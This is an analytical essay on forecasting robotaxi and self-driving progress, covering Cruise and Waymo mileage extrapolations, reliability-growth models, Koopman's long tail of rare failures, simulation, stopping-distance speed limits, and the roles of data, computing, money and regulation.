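In August 2023, participants in an online discussion of *AGI is easier than robotaxis* tried to estimate when robotaxis would provide a million rides a day without a person watching each car. One pointed out that the cumulative mileage of Cruise's cars was growing about tenfold a year. The original poster concluded that robotaxis would reach a million daily rides "sometime in 2025". Another participant extended the curve to nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027 (Americans drive about three trillion miles a year), but called the projection wildly speculative.

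The two projections do not quite follow from tenfold growth. If a cumulative total C grows tenfold every year, the distance driven per day is

C × ln 10 / 365.

Waymo's cars in California now drive about eight miles per ride, including empty miles, so a million rides a day would take about 8 million miles of driving a day. A fleet whose cumulative mileage grew tenfold a year would reach that daily rate at a total of about 1.3 billion miles. Cruise had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by late October 2023, so at that growth rate it would have reached 1.3 billion in about March 2026 and about 75 billion by the end of 2027. Reaching a trillion by then would have required growth of nearly 19-fold a year.

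Instead, mileage growth stopped within three months. Cruise lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors suspended Cruise's operations later that year and closed the business in December 2024. There was no sign of this in the earlier mileage figures, because growth had not slowed.

Other figures showed that the growth would be hard to sustain. The New York Times, quoted in the same discussion, reported that Cruise had 400 cars, each costing $150,000 to $200,000, and employed 1.5 operations workers per car. General Motors was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, 42% more than a year earlier.

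Each Waymo now provides about 18 rides a day. At that rate, a million daily rides would take some 54,000 cars. These would have cost Cruise $8 billion to $11 billion at its price per car, or about four years of its budget. Cruise would have needed about 81,000 operations workers if its staffing per car had stayed the same. Some savings were likely as the fleet grew, but they would have had to come very quickly for Cruise to meet the projection.

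The New York Times also reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* says that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the figure was how often the cars asked for help. Either way, rides without a person ready to help were further off than the mileage suggested.

### Extrapolating Waymo's mileage

*Autonomous vehicle timeline* (2025) projects when driverless cars will account for nearly all driving in the United States. It estimates that Waymo drove 27 million miles in 2024 and assumes that this was a quarter of all autonomous driving, which would mean that about one mile in 30,000 was autonomous. It projects that driverless cars will account for nearly all driving by around 2034 if autonomous miles triple every year, or by around 2044 if they grow by 75% a year, Waymo's average from 2014 to 2024.

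The faster rate is too high even for the period it comes from. Waymo's mileage rose from 100,000 in 2014 to about 8 million in 2019, an 80-fold increase in five years, or 2.4-fold a year. Using 2.4-fold instead would move the earlier date to about 2036. Most of those miles were driven with a safety driver on board, so the series combines supervised testing with the later driverless service.

The estimate for 2024 was too low, since Waymo drove about 28 million driverless miles in the second half of that year alone. This helps explain why its 2025 mileage beat both projections.

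| Year | Projected, growing 75% a year | Projected, tripling every year | Waymo's driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 47 million | 81 million | About 121 million |
| 2026 | 83 million | 243 million | About 101 million in the first half |

Waymo's annual mileage grew 2.4-fold, from about 74 million miles in the year to June 2025 to 175 million in the year to June 2026, which is between the two assumed rates. Most of this growth came before 2026. EVMagz gives the cumulative total for June 2025 as 96 million miles.

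Growth in rides has slowed too. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* projected a million by early 2026. In November 2026, Waymo was giving only a little over half a million rides a week, according to Popa.

Rides in California fell in July and August, while Waymo's freeway service was mostly suspended, then reached a record in September, 50% higher than a year earlier. Waymo's mileage there nearly doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, but Hubbard found that 48% of those miles were driven without a passenger. Recent growth in mileage therefore overstates growth in use.

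The date of near-universal use depends almost entirely on which of these growth rates continues. Waymo and Tesla together now drive about 4.5 million driverless miles a week, or one in every 14,000 miles driven in the US.

| Growth rate | Where the rate comes from | All US driving |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling every year | The optimistic projection | 2035 |
| 2.4-fold a year | Waymo's mileage, year to June 2026 | 2037 |
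| 75% a year | Waymo's mileage, 2014–2024 | 2043 |
| 50% a year | Waymo's California rides, September 2025–September 2026 | 2050 |
| 19% a year | Waymo's quarterly mileage, late 2025 to mid-2026 | 2082 |

These dates assume that growth never slows, even when most driving is already driverless. If growth followed an S-curve, each date would be later. The 2025 projection has been much more accurate than the one for Cruise so far, but it has been tested for less than two years.

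### Three kinds of error

A forecast about robots can be wrong about how fast the technology improves, how reliable it has to be, or whether money, law and public acceptance will allow it to spread.

| Forecast | Main error |
|---|---|
| Moravec's universal robots by 2010 | Technology: faster computers did not bring general ability |
| A third of combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 | Reliability and money |
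| Driverless cars from major carmakers by about 2020 | Reliability and money |
| Musk's million robotaxis by 2020 | Reliability |
| Brooks's free-ranging taxis no earlier than 2032 | Reliability: remote help made a lower level sufficient |
| A million Cruise rides a day in 2025 | Law, public acceptance and money |
| Brooks's dismissal of Tesla in January 2026 | Technology: Tesla removed its safety monitors sooner than expected |
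| A million Waymo rides a week by early 2026 | Fleet growth, demand and the freeway suspension |

A forecaster who misjudges the required reliability can be wrong by many years even if the technical trend continues as expected. Suppose a car averages 1,000 miles between serious mistakes and a forecaster thinks it is nearly ready. Waymo's human benchmark is one injury crash every 265,000 miles, so the car must improve 265-fold, or about eight doublings, to match it. That takes about eight years if reliability doubles every year and more than 13 at the rate METR measured for Tesla.

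Sceptics can be too pessimistic. Brooks assumed that a taxi service would need cars that could handle every situation alone. Waymo started sooner than that would have allowed because its cars could request help from a person, so the software needed to recognise most difficult situations but did not have to solve them all. The service therefore needs enough staff to respond. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sent so many requests for confirmation that some cars had to wait for a reply.

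## Reasons the trends might continue or slow

A forecast that extends a past growth rate assumes that each doubling of reliability will take as long as the last. Whether this holds depends partly on how long the remaining kinds of failure take to appear, and partly on whether developers can keep adding miles, computing and money at the same rate.

### A model of learning from failures

Suppose a car can fail in many ways, some common and some very rare, and engineers permanently fix each kind of failure the first time it happens. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out the mathematics for a program that memorises the right answer to each type of example. The same steps apply to the car:

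1. Number the kinds of failure from the most common to the rarest. Let kind i happen c × i^(−a) times per mile, where c is the frequency of the most common kind and a is greater than 1. If a is 2, the second kind is a quarter as frequent as the first and the third is a ninth as frequent.
2. In n miles, a kind with frequency f happens n × f times on average, so the chance that it has not happened yet is exp(−nf).
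3. Engineers have therefore probably seen and fixed most kinds that happen more than once in n miles, and few of the rarer ones. The boundary is where c × i^(−a) = 1/n, which gives i = (cn)^(1/a). Call this number k.
4. The remaining failure rate is roughly the sum of the frequencies beyond k, which is about c × k^(1−a) / (a − 1).
5. Replacing k with (cn)^(1/a) shows that the failure rate is proportional to n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

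For example, if the most common failure happens once every 100 miles and a = 2, then after 10,000 miles engineers have fixed about ten kinds of failure, and the car averages about 1,000 miles between failures. After a million miles, 100 times as far, they have fixed about 100 kinds, and the average has risen tenfold to about 10,000 miles.

| a | Miles needed to double reliability | Doubling time if cumulative miles double every year |
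|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,048 times as many | 11 years |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 3 years |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 2 years |
| 3 | 2.8 times as many | 1.5 years |
| Very large | Twice as many | 1 year |

In this model, reliability grows exponentially only while cumulative mileage does. Suppose a is 2 and Waymo's engineers learn from every driverless mile. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, so its reliability would double at about 1.1 billion. That would take two years if the total doubled every year. At the recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would take four years, and the next doubling of reliability would take 16.

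The last row of the table is a limit because, if there is always another, rarer kind of failure, reliability can at best grow in proportion to the miles driven. Brady, Anderson and Ball derive a similar limit for large computer programs in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They conclude that 10,000 hours of testing can produce an average of at most about 10,000 hours between failures, and usually less.

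### The Duane model

Engineers had noticed this pattern in test records long before Hutter's derivation. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), J. T. Duane found it in 1964 in records of complex aircraft accessories. In the Duane model, the failure rate after a testing time t is

αt^(−β),

where α sets the starting level and β is the growth slope. This is the same formula as before, with β equal to 1 − 1/a.

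*Power law (Duane) model*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives typical slopes of 0.3 to 0.6, which correspond to values of a between about 1.4 and 2.5. At these slopes, doubling reliability would take between three and ten times as much testing.

In NIST's worked example, a system fails ten times in 1,500 hours, with three failures in the first 43 hours and only two in the last 700. The fitted slope is 0.52, and the mean time between failures at the end is 310 hours, about twice the average over the whole test. With so few failures, the 80% confidence interval for that final figure is wide, from 158 to 549 hours.

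We can roughly estimate the slope for Waymo. Zhao and colleagues note that the company cited 1.4 million miles of road testing to Congress in 2016, and in a later paper they report that the total had passed 20 million by 2020. Between the 2015 and 2019 reporting years, miles per disengagement rose nearly 11-fold while total mileage rose about 14-fold, a slope of about 0.9. From 2019 to 2025, total mileage rose about ninefold but miles per disengagement rose only 1.5-fold, a slope of about 0.2.

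The first slope is well above the usual range and the second is below it. A shortage of easy faults could explain the fall, but so could Waymo's move to harder streets and new vehicles, so the slopes are not reliable estimates of a. Each company also has only one learning curve, and Hutter found that a single curve gets noisier relative to its height as learning continues.

### Repairs that fail

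Repairs are often imperfect, but this does not always change the long-term trend. If a repair removes only part of a fault, the fault will reappear and engineers can try again. Common faults return quickly, so engineers get many chances to fix them. Progress is slower by a constant factor, but the exponent stays the same. Brady and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when 15% of repairs fail.

Faults that engineers can never fix would limit how reliable autonomous cars can become. If such faults cause 5% of the original failures, reliability can improve at most 20-fold, no matter how many miles the cars drive.

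Failing to stop for school buses may be a stubborn fault of this kind. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes in a 2026 article that a school district tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for the buses, but it didn't work (Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*). He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one neural network handles most of the task from camera images to steering, makes such faults harder to correct. Engineers can rewrite a faulty rule, but with a network they have to work out which training examples will change its behaviour.

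Large fleets have also probably encountered railway crossings many times, because crossings are common. Yet *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes an August 2026 report from a driver who said the latest version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train. A single report does not show how often this happens, but the failure was probably not caused by too few miles of driving.

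Repairs can also introduce new faults. If each repair created a fault as frequent as the one it removed, reliability would not improve. Software developers reduce this risk by rerunning old tests after every change, which catches new faults in situations they have already tested.

### A changing world

Even perfect fixes would not eliminate failures if new kinds kept appearing. Koopman gives examples of local events that change how people drive, including Halloween, road closures for foot races, and students running across a busy street from their bus just before a lecture.

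Suppose engineers fix each new kind of situation after the first failure it causes, so that each kind causes exactly one failure. If the world produces 200 new kinds a year, all common enough to appear soon, and a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, new kinds alone will cause about one failure per million miles. This rate will not fall as the fleet gains experience.

Doubling the fleet would halve the failure rate per mile, because the same 200 failures would be spread over twice the miles. But if the company doubles its fleet by entering new cities, it may also encounter twice as many new kinds of failure, and the rate would stay the same.

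A machine can also become less reliable when conditions change, even though it has fewer faults. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test first in the cold and then in the heat. The cold test misses faults that appear only at high temperatures. Brady and colleagues report that in software companies, a second tester often quickly finds important bugs in a program that the first tester had passed. Similarly, moving a driverless car to a new city can make it less reliable by exposing faults that did not appear where it drove before.

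### Koopman's rare surprises

Koopman's main argument is that most of the danger may come from a huge number of very rare events. In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two hypothetical cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles:

- The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each kind appears about ten times, so engineers can probably fix them all.
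- The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each once every 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only about 1% of them. After engineers fix those, the car averages 1.01 million miles between surprises, almost no improvement.

The two cars have the same initial failure rate, but engineers could tell them apart by how often surprises repeat. If engineers made no repairs, each car would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. About 900 of the first car's would be repeats, compared with about five of the second's.

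The second car's failure rate would fall by 63% after 100 billion miles, as long as the surprises it faces stayed the same. Waymo would need about 500 years to drive that far at its current pace, while all American drivers together do so in about 12 days. Fleet size therefore matters a great deal if Koopman is right about the number of rare events.

Nobody has published the distribution of driving failure frequencies, and it may not be a power law. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite research suggesting that the failure rates of software faults form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If driving failures follow the same pattern, each doubling of testing would bring a small gain at first and a larger one later, so early data would understate the long-term prospects.

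Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that fixing the failures found while driving is not enough, and that cars also need to detect when they face something unfamiliar. They could then slow down or ask a remote worker for help. In the 2026 article, Koopman says robotaxi companies have already adopted this approach, but warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A remote worker may also need tens of seconds to understand what is happening.

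Koopman thinks it will easily take another decade for cars to handle enough rare cases by themselves, if they ever can. But a robotaxi service can be safer than human drivers long before that. Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, even though they still make mistakes around construction sites and school buses.

### Simulation as a substitute for miles

Simulated driving is much cheaper than real driving. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times as many as it had driven on roads. If simulated miles were as informative as real ones and reliability grew with the square root of miles, simulation would have made its cars about 22 times as reliable as road testing alone would have.

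Simulated tests are less informative than real-world tests because, as Koopman pointed out in 2018, a simulator tests only what its developers have thought of. It may combine familiar things in unexpected ways, but it cannot reveal kinds of events they did not anticipate.

Simulation is more useful after an unexpected event has happened once. Engineers can recreate the event, vary the speeds, lighting and positions, and train the car on all the versions. One real failure can then lead them to fix many similar ones.

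This could make a large difference to Koopman's second car. If its 100,000 kinds of surprise formed 2,000 families of 50, and engineers could fix a whole family after seeing one member, a billion miles of testing would remove 39% of the failures instead of 1%. With 200 families of 500, it would remove more than 99%. How far progress continues may therefore depend more on how much rare events have in common than on how many there are.

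Tesla is pursuing this approach. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its work on self-driving and humanoid robots, discussed end-to-end models and closed-loop simulation at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026 (新浪网, *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解*, 2026). The gains on real roads will depend on how realistic the simulator is, because some programs that do well in simulation fail in real buildings.

### The march of nines

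Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, describes progress as a "march of nines". A car that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, a car that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said "every single nine is the same amount of work". Around 2014, he had a perfect ride in a Waymo prototype and wrongly concluded that self-driving was close, because a demonstration needs only the first nine.

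Karpathy recalled that Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years, which would mean reliability doubled every six to nine months. METR later estimated a doubling time of 20 months for Tesla's supervised system, and at that rate one nine takes five and a half years. Karpathy was unsure of his figure, so the difference is weak evidence of a slowdown.

Karpathy meant the march of nines as a reason for patience, but it is more optimistic than the earlier model of learning from failures. If every nine takes the same amount of work, a company that does the same amount of work each year will improve exponentially. In the earlier model, when *a* = 2, every nine takes 100 times as many miles as the last.

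The number of nines required also matters. Russell Ong, a product manager at iMerit, a company that labels data on rare driving situations, told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be content with 99.9%, but that carmakers had learned they needed closer to 99.997%. Going from 99.9% to 99.997% means making failures 33 times rarer, which would take about 1,100 times the miles if a were 2. iMerit profits from demand for such data, so it has an interest in a high requirement.

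### Whether general models change the rate

Patel objected to using the history of self-driving to predict progress in other areas. Developers spent much of that time teaching cars to recognise their surroundings and respond sensibly to slightly unfamiliar situations. General-purpose models can now do much of this without special training. Using them for a new job might therefore be more like moving a driverless car to another city than like starting again.

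If Patel is right, the same advantage should help new robots and cars. Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still make mistakes and have many gaps. Navigation tests partly support both views. GPT-6 Astra beat specially trained systems in simulation but did much worse on a real robot.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect systems that learn general rules to progress faster. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's memorising program with one that learns from data built by layers of rules, much as grammar builds sentences. Once the second program has seen enough examples to work out the rules, it can handle combinations it has never seen. Its error therefore follows an S-curve, falling little at first and then rapidly. Experiments with neural networks on artificial data confirmed this.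 Driving may have rules of this kind, but it also has local customs and exceptions that a program must learn separately.

Supporters of end-to-end learning argue that Tesla's cars have already begun to improve faster. *Tesla的FSD凭什么领先？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, describes how version 12 of Full Self-Driving replaced most of Tesla's hand-written city-driving rules with one network in early 2024. Whenever a driver acts differently from the software, Tesla can use the disagreement as a training example. The essay, written by a Tesla owner, reports that the system now does more than 99% of the driving and that each version is visibly better.

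METR's data give this argument some support, because METR found no clear slowdown in any of the areas it examined, including Tesla's system. But steady exponential growth does not show that end-to-end learning improves faster than the model of learning from failures predicts. With *a* = 2, Tesla's 20-month doubling time would require only that the cumulative miles it learned from doubled every ten months.

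### How stopping distance limits speed

Unlike reliability, the speed of a car has a limit that we can calculate. The car must be able to stop within the distance its sensors can see. If it travels at speed v and takes a time t to react, it covers a distance vt before it starts braking. It then slows down at a rate b, which takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2. The total stopping distance is

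vt + v²/(2b).

Chinese rules published in June 2026 require level 3 cars travelling at 120 km/h to detect what is ahead from at least 130 metres, according to 虎嗅's *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (2026). At that speed (33.3 m/s), a car that reacts in half a second travels 17 metres before braking. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 111 metres to stop, for a total of 128.

If S is the distance at which the sensors can reliably detect an obstacle, the highest safe speed is

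v = b × (√(t² + 2S/b) − t).

| Sensor range | Highest safe speed, half-second reaction | Highest safe speed, instant reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 72 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 200 m | 152 km/h | 161 km/h |
| 400 m | 219 km/h | 228 km/h |

Faster computers can add little to a car's highest safe speed. With a sensor range of 200 metres, even an instant reaction would raise that speed by only 6%. Better sensors help more, but doubling their range from 200 to 400 metres raises it by only 44%. The fourfold rise in lidar's range for dark objects since 2007 roughly doubled the highest safe speed.

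Tyres and weather also limit safe speed. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 3 metres per second every second, a range of 200 metres allows 119 km/h instead of 152. A bend or the crest of a hill can shorten the view, whatever the sensor. Since 152 km/h is already above most motorway speed limits, future progress in road driving will probably be mainly in reliability and the variety of conditions in which cars can operate.

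### The supply of miles

Waymo's quarterly mileage has recently grown much more slowly than before, so its progress should slow too if learning depends on its own driverless miles. Tesla had registered only 476 robotaxis in Texas by 22 September 2026, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, but it has a larger source of data than Waymo because it can learn from about 7 million customer-owned cars. Leading Chinese carmakers record 200 million kilometres of driver-assistance data a day, according to 虎嗅, more than twice what Waymo's cars drive in a quarter.

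Some miles of driving data are more useful than others, partly because a person in the car may take over before the software's mistake becomes clear. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo suggested in 2025 that choosing training examples better might help, in addition to collecting more data, so useful examples may be harder to get than more miles.

New hardware can also make old data less valuable. 虎嗅 argues that if Tesla added lidar to its cars, its 10 billion miles of camera-only data would become useless, and retraining the system to a usable standard would take at least two to three years. This probably overstates the loss of data, because the recordings could still train the part of the system that uses cameras.

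The best evidence that a company was short of driving miles would be flat yearly mileage while most of its failures were of kinds it had never seen. If most failures were repeats, as with Waymo's school buses, more miles would help little, and the company would need fixes that work. Companies do not publish how many of their failures are new and how many are repeats.

### Training and onboard computing

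虎嗅 estimates that Tesla will have training computers equivalent to about 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, compared with about 90,000 for all Chinese carmakers combined. Progress from adding computers could slow if developers stop adding them because of the cost, or if adding more no longer reduces failures in closed-loop tests. In Waymo's 2025 experiment, failures were still falling at the largest training budget.

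The computer in the car is a tighter constraint. It has to respond in a fraction of a second, and its price and power use affect every vehicle. *马斯克最新访谈* (吴, 2026) reports a 2026 interview in which Elon Musk told the investor Ron Baron that the whole of Tesla depended on AI5, the company's next onboard chip. Tesla plans to use AI5 in cars and humanoid robots, and to continue training on Nvidia's chips.

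Some Tesla owners have already run into the limits of onboard computing. One, who wrote the 虎嗅 essay, replaced a Model X with a smaller Model Y because the Model Y's newer computer could run the latest software. Onboard computing would clearly be holding back progress if new software versions regularly stopped working on recent cars, or if a company's large models drove much better in simulation than the smaller versions that fit in its cars.

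Better use of a small model can delay the need for a larger one. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a small model could match a larger one if it generated many possible paths and grouped similar ones. Beyond a certain point, however, the larger model needed less computation to achieve the same result.

### Investment and permission

Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo had few cars because they were not yet economical. A software company can serve another customer by running another copy of its model, but a robotaxi company has to build and maintain another car. It also has to pay remote workers, and Koopman asks whether companies can operate with few enough of them to make a profit.

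Preventing each failure also becomes more expensive as reliability improves, if Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same work. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 failures a year and each nine costs $1 billion. The first nine prevents 900 failures, at $1.1 million each. The second prevents 90, at $11 million each, and the third prevents nine, at $111 million each. The cost per failure prevented stays the same only if the fleet grows tenfold with every nine. Investors therefore have less reason to pay for further reliability when a fleet stops growing, unless regulators or customers demand it.

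Regulators can limit the growth of robotaxi fleets even when money is available. In August 2026, *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check* (Huang, 2026) reported that Musk had become noticeably more cautious about robotaxis after disappointing quarterly results. If regulation were the main constraint, we would expect fleets to grow quickly wherever regulators allowed them. If fleets stayed small there too, and the cost per ride and the number of remote workers per car stopped falling, money would be the more likely constraint.
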